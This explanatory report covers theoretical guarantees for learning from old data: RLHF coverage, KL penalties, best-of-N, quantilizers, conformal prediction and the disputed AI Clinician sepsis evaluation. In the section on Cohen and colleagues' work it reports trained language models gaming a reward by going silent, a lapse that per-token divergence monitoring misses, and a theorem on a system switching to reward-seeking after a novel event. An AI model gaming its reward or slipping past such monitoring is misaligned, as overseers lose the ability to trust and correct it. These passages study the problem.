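The Bradley–Terry model rules out circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Groups of people can easily have such preferences, so some researchers drop the reward and look for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering only one such policy is not enough to learn one. In their theorem, the coverage coefficient is at most 2 and there are only two candidate preference models, one of them correct, yet no method can push the error below a fixed amount under both models, however much data it has.

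Data can cover the best policy well and still not identify it, because checking that a policy is the best requires data on its rivals. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equally often and never gives C, and people are evenly split between A and B. In one possible world, C ties with A and always beats B, so "always give A" is unbeaten. In another, C ties with B and always beats A, so "always give B" is unbeaten. The comparisons involve only A and B, so they look the same in both worlds. If the trained model gives A and B equally often, C beats it 75 per cent of the time in either world. If it favours one of them, C beats it more often than that in one of the worlds.

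Huang and colleagues get a positive result by assuming more. If every policy has a strong rival among the responses the reference model often gives, a repeated version of χPO finds a nearly unbeaten policy.

### Can the KL penalty work without pessimism?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They prove that developers who use a KL penalty can train on their best estimates, without pessimism, and need coverage of only one policy. Their theorem includes general preferences, the case where Huang and colleagues proved this impossible.

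Both theorems are correct, and they measure success differently. Wu and colleagues include the KL penalty in the score of both the trained model and its rival. A rival that gives C, which the reference model never gives, receives an infinite penalty, so the comparison excludes the rival that caused the difficulty. Their guarantee also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is about 485 million for β = 0.05, so it is too weak to be useful in the example where DPO went wrong with 1,000 comparisons.

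This factor gets worse for sequences of decisions. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* gives a method without pessimism whose data requirement includes the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β), where H is the number of steps. With five steps and β = 1, the factor is about ten trillion. A pessimistic version of the same method removes it, which seems a good reason to keep pessimism even when a proof doesn't require it.

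These papers focus on the penalised score because methods can learn it faster, with error that can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the KL penalty, using pessimism and assuming coverage of the best policy, and shows that the amount of data must grow with the coverage coefficient. For a family of stricter penalties that includes chi-squared, its analysis needs no coverage assumption.

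These results are about the penalised score, so a bound on the reward has to be derived from them. If the trained model is within ε of the best penalised score, its reward can fall short of a comparator's by up to ε plus β times the comparator's divergence from the reference model. For example, a comparator that always gives a response the reference model gives 1 in 100 times has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. With β = 0.05, that adds 0.23 to the possible shortfall. With the chi-squared penalty, the added term grows with C, so the reward bound depends on coverage through the penalty even though the theorem doesn't assume coverage.

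A smaller β reduces the added term but requires more data. In the result for KL, the data requirement grows with 1/(β × ε), so shrinking β in proportion to ε brings back the slow rate of 1/ε². A follow-up paper, *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), proves fast rates for the KL divergence in the other direction, which averages over the reference model's responses. The slow rate returns in that setting too when the penalty is weak.

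### Picking the best of many responses

Developers can also leave the language model alone and use the reward model when someone asks a question. In best-of-N sampling, the reference model writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that its loss compared with a comparator is at most, up to constants and for rewards between 0 and 1,

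C × ln(1/ε) / N + √N × ε.

As N grows, the first term falls because the samples are more likely to include a good response, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. The table uses C = 10 and ε = 0.001. It also shows the chance that the samples include the overrated one-in-a-million response from before, which is selected whenever it appears.

| N | Bound on the loss | Chance of the overrated response |
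|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 2,700 | 0.08 | 0.27% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 63% |

Huang and colleagues also prove that in some problems the loss does grow like √N × ε. The best N depends on the reward model's error for each prompt, which developers usually don't know.

Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty when the model answers. It accepts or rejects sampled responses so that the final one comes approximately from the distribution that the penalty favours. Its bound is about √C × ε, or 0.003 in this example, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The bound doesn't get worse as N grows, because β controls how cautious the method is and N only has to be large enough. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's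 did not fall. Getting the full benefit still requires a good choice of β, which depends on C and ε.

Best-of-N also shows why nats are a poor measure of safety. Mroueh proves that its KL divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, and the matching chi-squared result limits C to N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. For N = 1,000 these limits are 5.9 nats and 500. The trained model in the first example was only 1.06 nats from the reference model, much closer than best-of-1,000 can get, but with a coefficient of 10,000 it could increase the reward model's errors far more.

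*The Coverage Principle* (October 2025) makes a related argument about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It shows that the probability a model gives to good responses determines whether further training or best-of-N can succeed. If the model solves a problem correctly one time in 100, 300 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including a correct solution. If it does so one time in a million, the same chance requires three million samples. Developers usually track the average prediction error, which can be a poor guide to this probability. But the paper also proves that learning to predict text improves coverage of good responses, and does so faster than it reduces the prediction error.

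### Quantilizers

The guarantees so far are about reward, whereas a quantilizer limits harms that nobody included in the reward. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. A quantilizer ranks possible responses by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the responses of a reference model. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best-scoring 1 per cent.

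The proof takes one line. A quantilizer never makes a response more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, so for any cost that can't be negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

With q = 0.01, a harm that occurs once in a million base responses occurs at most once in 10,000. This bound holds for any harm, however wrong the scores are, so it doesn't require realizability or the Bradley–Terry model. Best-of-N gives the same kind of bound, because it can make a response at most N times as likely. A KL limit doesn't cap the increase at a fixed multiple, which is why it allowed the rise from 0.000001 to 0.1 in the earlier example.

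A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers Taylor's optimality theorem the important part of the work. If developers know that their base policy is safe, and know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative, a quantilizer is the best they can do.

The bound is only useful for harms that are very rare in the base model. If the base model causes some harm in 1 per cent of its responses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause it every time. *When to use quantilization*, another LessWrong post, states the corresponding assumption that the people who wrote the reward may have forgotten some failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. It is also hard to confirm that a harm is rarer than one in a million. At 95 per cent confidence, this takes about three million responses with no case of the harm, and someone has to recognise the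 harm if it occurs.

If a model gives ten million responses a day, a one-in-a-million harm happens about ten times a day, and the quantilizer could raise that to 1,000. The factor-of-100 bound applies only to a single choice from the base distribution. If a system makes ten choices in a row and quantilizes each one separately, the factors multiply and the limit becomes 100¹⁰.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

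Developers usually trust the people whose writing the reference model imitates, or at least trust them not to do certain things, rather than trusting the reference model itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that a model kept close to an imitator isn't necessarily close to the people it imitates.

Their simplest example is a coin. The trusted person never plays heads. The imitator has learned this almost perfectly and plays heads 0.5 per cent of the time, so the person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. A trained system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes plays heads and the person never does. Training an imitator to predict people reduces the person's divergence from the imitator but doesn't limit the system's divergence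 from the person.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. Take any explanation that fits the records so far, and any event that has never happened. A slightly longer explanation, in which people behave the same way until that event and then do whatever earns the most reward, fits the records equally well. The imitator therefore has to give the longer explanation some weight, which depends only on how many extra bits it takes to describe.

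When the event does happen, a trained system can start pursuing reward with a KL divergence of roughly those extra bits. If the description takes 100 extra bits, the divergence totals about 69 nats over the system's whole lifetime. Over a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), that averages 0.00007 nats per token. The bound doesn't depend on the trusted people's own behaviour, so it holds even if they would never act this way.

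More training data helps very little. New kinds of events keep happening, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training would find it, and the ideal imitator can't exist on a real computer. The result is also specific to KL. A quantilizer over whole lifetimes with q = 0.01 could raise the probability of reward-seeking behaviour by a factor of 100 at most, so if the imitator gave that behaviour a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it would still be negligible. But nobody can sample and rank whole lifetimes, and if each step were quantilized instead, the factors would multiply across steps.

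To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral without the extra training played the student and served as the reference. The teacher earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Instead of penalizing divergence from the reference, the researchers capped it at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token transcript.

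The trained teachers learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the rating program scored as neutral, so silence reliably earned reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent afterwards added almost none. A KL limit of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the reference model would show once in 22,000 transcripts. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers would behave this way even that often.

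GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the silences were at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor only divergence per token would therefore miss the problem. These 2024 results come from a few training runs, and the researchers say they support parts of the argument without directly confirming the theorem.

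The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose that under one explanation a person sends a certain email 30 per cent of the time and otherwise waits, while under another the person always waits. The imitator sends the email with probability 0, waits with probability 0.7, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

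If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person, and the system never does anything the person would never do. If the set is broad enough, the true explanation stays in it with high probability, but this again assumes realizability, meaning that the true explanation was among the candidates to begin with.

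Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the imitator asking for help shrinks towards zero over time. Meanwhile, somebody has to be available to answer, and the system may do little without them. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might leave out the explanation that matters.

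## Does the guarantee hold for each person or only on average?

Nearly all the guarantees described so far, for both hospital policies and language models, are about averages over everyone the policy serves, so a policy can beat its comparator on average and still seriously harm one group.

Suppose a fifth of the patients at the clinic with three treatments are over 70, with these success rates:

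| | Share of patients | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Over 70 | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 68% |

If 10,000 patients switch from A to B, the treatment works for 1,440 more of the younger patients and 640 fewer of the older ones. B beats A on average, as promised, but successes among older patients fall by more than half. Giving B to younger patients and A to older ones would work for 74 per cent of patients. The clinic can find that policy only if it records age and its candidate policies include ones that depend on age.

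Scoring methods by their average results can also settle in advance which one wins. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical rules predict people's behaviour at least as well as experts do, and later studies mostly agreed. In one collection of 136 predictions, rules were clearly better in 46 per cent and experts in less than 6 per cent. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the scoring makes this result true almost by definition, because statistical methods look for the rule with the best average record. Meehl knew that such a rule can miss facts about a particular case. For example, a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays won't go this Friday with a broken leg. Meehl accepted that an expert might notice the leg, but wanted to score the expert's guesses on average too.

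### How conformal prediction makes its promise

Statisticians have studied the gap between average and per-case guarantees most closely in conformal prediction, which replaces a program's single answer with a list of possible answers, called a prediction set. Set coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the true answer.

Suppose a program gives a probability to each possible diagnosis of a skin condition, and a hospital wants lists that contain the right diagnosis 90 per cent of the time. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

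1. Train the program on some of the labelled cases, and keep 100 others for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, calculate a score, which is one minus the probability that the program gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the program did badly.
3. Sort the scores and use the 91st smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.93, which means every diagnosis that the program considers at least 7 per cent likely.

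With n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n = 100 and α = 0.1, so 101 × 0.9 = 90.9 and the rank is 91.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If no scores are tied, the new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores. The list contains the true diagnosis if that rank is 91 or lower, and the probability of such a rank is 91/101, or 90.1 per cent.

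Unlike the earlier proofs, this one doesn't need realizability or Bellman completeness. The guarantee holds even if the program is bad, but a bad program produces long lists. The proof does need exchangeability, which can fail if the hospital buys a new camera or starts to treat children. Exchangeability can also fail because doctors act on the lists and so change which patients come back.

### Who gets the wrong lists

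The 90 per cent is an average over patients. Suppose nine-tenths of the patients have light skin, and their lists contain the right diagnosis 95 per cent of the time. For the remaining tenth, who have dark skin, the figure is 45 per cent. The average is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90,

exactly as promised. Among 10,000 patients, 450 with light skin and 550 with dark skin get a list without the right diagnosis, so the smaller group gets more than half of the wrong lists.

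The length of a list can mislead doctors too. A commenter on *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, pointed out that people may trust a list with only one diagnosis too much. If half of the patients get a single diagnosis that is right 84 per cent of the time, and the other half get longer lists that contain the right diagnosis 96 per cent of the time, the average is again 90 per cent, but a doctor would naturally take the single diagnosis as a sign that the program was sure.

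With numerical predictions, the usual method gives everyone an interval of the same width. Suppose a program predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. For the half who are routine cases, its errors are spread evenly between one day too low and one day too high. For the complicated half, they are spread evenly between ten days too low and ten days too high. Pooling the errors gives everyone an interval of plus or minus eight days, which contains the true length of stay for every routine patient and 80 per cent of the complicated ones. The routine patients get an interval about nine times as wide as they need. Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, proves that pooling worsens a standard score for probability forecasts by an amount that no extra data or tuning can reduce.

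### One calibration, many patients

The 90 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets that the hospital might have collected. It has only one, and patients live with the threshold it happens to produce. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the exact distribution of the resulting set coverage for independent cases without ties. With 100 calibration cases, it is Beta(91, 10), a distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. There is a 45 per cent chance that the hospital's real set coverage is below 90 per cent. The same formula gives these figures for other sizes:

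| Calibration cases | Mean set coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of less than 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, researchers in machine learning and diabetes care, focus on this variation in their critique, *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). They argue that the standard guarantee, often advertised as valid for calibration sets of any size, effectively assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of predictions, whereas a hospital would calibrate once and use the same threshold for many patients. They trained a program to recognise nine types of colon tissue and calibrated it many times. With ten cases each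 time, 19 per cent of the calibrations gave set coverage below 85 per cent, close to the 20 per cent in the table.

They also say that guarantees for a single calibration become useful only with very large calibration sets. This seems overstated. By the formula they quote, a hospital with 200 cases can be 98.5 per cent confident that its set coverage is at least 85 per cent. But it would need about 2,400 cases to be 95 per cent confident that coverage is at least 89 per cent.

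A hospital can also choose a higher threshold. With 100 cases, using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st gives more than 95 per cent confidence that set coverage is at least 90 per cent. The lists get longer, because set coverage then averages 95 per cent. With fewer than 29 cases, even the highest score is too low a threshold for this guarantee, and the hospital would have to list every diagnosis.

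### What a hospital can promise each patient

Under a per-case guarantee, the 90 per cent rate would hold for every patient, given that patient's measurements. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

The reason is that detailed measurements make every patient unique. Suppose the hospital has never had a patient with exactly these measurements. Patients exactly like this one might always have psoriasis, even if patients who differ very slightly never do. The hospital's records would look the same whether or not this were true, so a method whose guarantee holds for each patient must list psoriasis for this one at least 90 per cent of the time either way. The same argument applies to every other diagnosis. If there are 20 possible diagnoses, the lists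 must contain at least 18 on average.

A hospital could include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time without examining anyone, by listing all 20 diagnoses nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) states the corresponding result for numerical outcomes such as survival time, where the prediction sets become infinite.

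Weaker guarantees are still possible. Duchi proves guarantees for a particular calibration set and for groups of patients. The simplest way to protect a group is to calibrate it separately. With 100 calibration cases from patients with dark skin, the hospital can set a threshold for them alone, and the 90 per cent guarantee then applies to that group. Their lists get longer, and somebody has to identify the group in advance. Separate guarantees for women and for people over 70 also don't imply the same guarantee for women over 70.

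A high enough average coverage protects even groups that nobody thought of. If set coverage is 99 per cent overall, any group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients gets at least 90 per cent, even if every wrong list goes to that group. To guarantee the same 90 per cent for a group that makes up one in 100 patients, overall coverage would have to be 99.9 per cent.

The hospital can also set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, so that melanoma appears on the lists of at least 90 per cent of people who have it. This class-conditional guarantee matters when missing one disease is much worse than missing another, but it requires enough confirmed cases of each disease. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) recommends measuring how far a method falls short of a per-case guarantee, though measuring the shortfall doesn't provide that guarantee.

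### When the new cases are different

Average coverage can look almost normal after exchangeability fails, even though the method no longer works for some kinds of case. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three families of models that match images to written labels. They set the thresholds on photographs from 1,000 categories, with a target of 90 per cent, and then applied them to drawings from the same categories.

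With the scoring method that held up best, average set coverage fell only to about 86 per cent. But in the worst categories it was zero, so the right label never appeared on the list. Between 10 and 12 per cent of the categories had set coverage below 70 per cent. Chance can't explain this, because with 50 drawings per category, almost no categories would fall below 70 per cent if the method achieved 90 per cent in every category. Even on new photographs, where exchangeability held, the worst category had set coverage of only about 20 per cent.

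The average stayed high because the lists contained the right label 97 to 99 per cent of the time when the model's first guess was correct. When the first guess was wrong, the figure was 65 to 75 per cent. In most of the failing categories, the model was bad at recognising the drawings. Its performance on photographs barely predicted which categories these would be.

Sharma and Dutta then tried several repairs. Setting a separate threshold for each category on photographs helped with other photographs but not with drawings. Another method, which adjusts the scores using unlabelled drawings, brought the average back to 89 or 90 per cent but left the worst category at zero. Raising the target to 99.9 per cent lifted one model's worst category to only 31 per cent, and its lists averaged 453 labels. Only setting a separate threshold for each category on labelled drawings helped much, raising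 the worst category to 75 per cent.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains why labels from the new setting can be necessary. Suppose a second hospital sees many pale spots that the program considers unlikely to be melanoma. It could be that none of them is melanoma, or that many are. The first hospital's records and the second hospital's unlabelled images would be the same either way, so more unlabelled images wouldn't help. A method that protects melanoma patients if many of the spots are melanoma must list melanoma for many pale spots, which makes the lists needlessly long if none are.

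This result allows for any kind of change between the two hospitals. If melanoma becomes more common but looks the same in the program's inputs, the old threshold for melanoma still works. The second hospital therefore needs either an assumption about what has changed or some confirmed diagnoses of its own.

Han and colleagues also calculate that their method, which guarantees every category at once, needs at least 101 labelled examples of each of 1,000 categories, or 101,000 in total, for a target of 90 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent. If a category has fewer, the method has to put it on every list. The 50 drawings per category in Sharma and Dutta's test would not be enough, even if all of them were used for calibration. For nine tissue types, 56 examples of each would be enough.

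These are the smallest numbers that allow any useful threshold. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. Rare diseases require more diagnoses. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, a hospital would have to diagnose about 101,000 patients to find 101 cases. Han and colleagues prove that, for a fixed confidence level, no method that decides in advance how many examples of each category to label can have a label requirement that grows more slowly than theirs.

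### Misunderstandings and objections

In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Hullman lists four misconceptions found in medical papers, including that conformal prediction measures the uncertainty about an individual patient. A commentary in *Nature Medicine*, for example, promised "personalized measures of uncertainty". The 90 per cent coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the patient's own measurements, although the prediction set does. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) correctly states that average set coverage doesn't imply coverage for subgroups and that the guarantee may fail if the data change.

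Two other misconceptions are about changing data. The score measures how badly a possible diagnosis fits the program's prediction, and a program can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar patient. Some papers nevertheless describe the score as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it could detect that the population had changed. Hullman points out that even the least demanding methods that tolerate some changes in the data require somebody to choose which kinds of change to allow for, but other papers cite such methods as if they needed no extra assumptions.

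The fourth misconception leads people to reject the method altogether. Some papers argue that conformal prediction is unreliable for subgroups and changing populations, as if the simplest version were the only one. Hullman replies that other versions give guarantees for groups, for each diagnosis, or for specified kinds of change. Sharma and Dutta's results show how easily such a version can fail when its assumptions don't hold, but they don't justify dismissing every version.

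Hullman summarised and answered Recht's objections to conformal prediction in 2024. Recht considers an average guarantee the wrong promise for somebody who wants to know about one case, and points out that acting on the predictions can break exchangeability. Recht also complains that researchers care more about whether prediction sets contain the truth than about whether they are small enough to use. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, for example, the standard method can guarantee 95 per cent coverage only by listing every possible answer. Recht also argues that if people can correct their mistakes, a single prediction followed by further action is nearly as good as a set.

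Hullman accepts the limitations but not the conclusion. A list may remind a hurried doctor of a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed, and a longer list signals more doubt. Whether this helps depends on the decision and on what the doctor would see instead. Hullman also thinks Recht overlooks the guarantees for separate groups and diagnoses.

Recht's argument about correcting mistakes works well for a mild rash, where a doctor can try another cream if the first one fails, but badly for melanoma, where the delay may let the cancer spread. That risk is a reason to consider several diagnoses, but a doctor could do so using the program's top five, which come with no guarantee. Only experiments can show whether conformal sets help people more than such a list. In one experiment from Hullman's laboratory, described in *conformal prediction and people* (2024), the sets helped slightly with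 unfamiliar images but offered little benefit with familiar ones.

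## How have such guarantees been misread in claims about deployment?

People usually misread these results by leaving something out, such as what the system was compared with, what had to be true of the data, or which situations the data covered. Few products come with a proven guarantee, so most of the documented cases involve test scores or estimates from old records, which people misread in the same ways. The best-documented case is a program for treating sepsis.

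### What the AI Clinician study did

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs. It often lowers blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about the doses. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used offline learning to choose the doses in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

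The researchers trained the program on records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital. They summarised each patient's condition every four hours, for up to 72 hours, and sorted the summaries into 750 groups of similar cases. In each group, the program could choose among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The researchers excluded choices that doctors had rarely made, which is a sensible way to stay within the support of the data.

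The researchers built 500 versions of the program from different groupings of the patients. They estimated the value of each version's policy by importance sampling on patients held back from training, and kept the version with the highest lower confidence bound. They then evaluated that version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. All of these steps used past records, and the program did not treat any patients.

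### The missing comparator

The benchmark was the average behaviour of the doctors in the records. The abstract describes the value of the program's treatments as "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". Imperial College London's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, changed this to "more reliable treatment decisions than human doctors". The abstract used "reliably" to express the researchers' confidence in a difference between two averages, but the release used "reliable" to describe the program's decisions.

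The university also announced that the system could predict the best treatment strategy for patients, which is a much higher standard than outperforming the average doctor. The researchers share some of the blame, because they put "optimal treatment strategies" in their title. Their policy was optimal only within their estimated model, which had 750 kinds of patient, 25 combinations of doses and one decision every four hours.

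The comparator was also specific to a place and time. The records came from American hospitals between 2001 and 2016, but the team planned to try the program in British hospitals, which would want to know how it compares with their own doctors.

### The missing assumptions

To estimate from records how patients would have done on other doses, researchers have to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. If the records leave out any of this, the estimate is confounded, meaning that a difference between patients looks like an effect of treatment. The researchers also need enough patients who received the recommended doses, and they need to group patients in a way that keeps whatever matters about each patient's history.

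Three of the study's five authors had already co-written a warning about this kind of evaluation. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar policy on sepsis records from the same Boston database, also with 750 groups and 25 actions. Their test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment at every step, and importance sampling gave all the others a weight of zero. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

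The AI Clinician study avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and some other action 1 per cent. If the 24 other actions share the 1 per cent equally, each disagreement between doctor and program makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. Patients whose doctors disagreed with the program even once therefore still contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

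The study's other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. In the press release, one of the senior authors said that patients had "a better chance of survival" when the doctor's decision matched the program's. Gottesman and colleagues had drawn the same kind of graph for their own policy, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

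This happens because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. Most doses a policy can recommend are small compared with the highest doses doctors give, so a patient whose dose was far from the recommendation was usually very ill. The graph would look much the same whether the policy was good or bad.

Gottesman and colleagues also found that the recommendations depended heavily on how they grouped the patients. They sorted patients into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting four times from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original one only 26 per cent of the time.

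They give a rough formula for turning a policy's value into a death rate:

value ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200 × death rate),

where T is the average number of steps. The AI Clinician study used γ = 0.99, and its Boston patients had 14.4 steps on average. With these numbers, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17 per cent, which is close to the 16.4 per cent of patients who actually died in hospital in the second set of records. The program's 84.5 corresponds to about 1 per cent. It's hard to believe that better doses of fluids and vasopressors could save nearly everyone. If the estimate came mainly from patients who stayed for only four steps, the formula would give 6 per cent, but the estimate would then describe unusually short stays.

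### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the original study's evaluation in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that in the study's own results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the evaluation gave almost no weight to patients whom the program would have treated differently. Patients who died despite good care therefore lowered the doctors' score, but had almost no effect on the program's score if it would have chosen a different treatment.

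They also trained their own version on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both kinds of drug. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low for hours. They also objected to the four-hour steps, because blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. The record would then show a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor, and the program might learn that giving vasopressors to such patients is good practice.

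Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the program was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for clinical use. They pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used different patients and a different model, so one patient's chart was not evidence about the AI Clinician. That seems right. They also corrected a claim that 83.5 per cent of patients in the second database appeared to have sepsis. The figure was about 10 per cent when they included the patients Jeter and colleagues had left out.

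Their answer about the policy of giving no drugs is less convincing. They explained that importance sampling evaluates this policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these patients are the healthiest. They said the same bias couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the program recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. But their explanation implies that the method can rank a terrible policy above the doctors. A policy that recommends drugs can also benefit from the bias if the patients whose doctors happened to agree with it were healthier in ways that the 750 groups don't capture.

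The reply also reports a test of the model behind the program. In 2.5 million simulated stays, 22.47 per cent of patients died, compared with 22.5 per cent in the records. The agreement is impressive, but the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the test shows that the model can reproduce outcomes under the old policy without showing that it can predict them under the new one.

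The researchers were careful about deployment from the start, calling for clinical trials in the original paper and several times in the reply. Some readers were less careful. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such recommendations, credits models like the AI Clinician with "immense potential to reduce mortality", from around 13 per cent to around 5 per cent. It cites another source for those figures but doesn't mention alongside them any of the assumptions such an estimate needs.

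### What newer studies of hospital records found

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (July 2026), Spear, Pope and Sebire applied a standard check from medical statistics to the sepsis problem. In a randomised trial, chance makes the treatment groups similar in age, blood pressure and so on. With hospital records, researchers try to achieve this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. If the weights are right, the treatment groups should look alike after weighting, which statisticians call covariate balance.

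On test records, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two of up to 18 steps, or about eight hours of a three-day record. When the researchers considered only the five fluid levels and ignored vasopressors, weighting helped for four steps. One reason is that the number of possible treatment sequences grows quickly. With 25 choices at each step, there are 15,625 sequences after three steps, nearly one for every admission in the AI Clinician's training data.

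Spear and colleagues showed that two common ways of controlling extreme weights only seemed to fix the problem. Over many steps, these corrections give nearly every patient the same weight, which is equivalent to not weighting at all.

They conclude that either the studies have a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy for long sequences. In either case, nobody can currently call the studies statistically robust. The learned policies could still be good, but even passing the check wouldn't prove it, because the check compares only recorded measurements and could miss differences in unrecorded factors such as frailty.

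Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found a different way to get a false improvement. Rhee trained policies to choose drugs that prevent blood clots, using records of 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The reward was based mainly on how disabled patients were three months later. With one version of this reward, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

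The result also passed a common test for confounding. To explain it away, an unrecorded factor would have to make both the treatment and the outcome about 18 times as likely. But disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and severity also affects which drugs doctors choose. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. The estimated improvement fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. With disability after one year as the outcome, the improvement fell from 0.0133 to slightly below zero.

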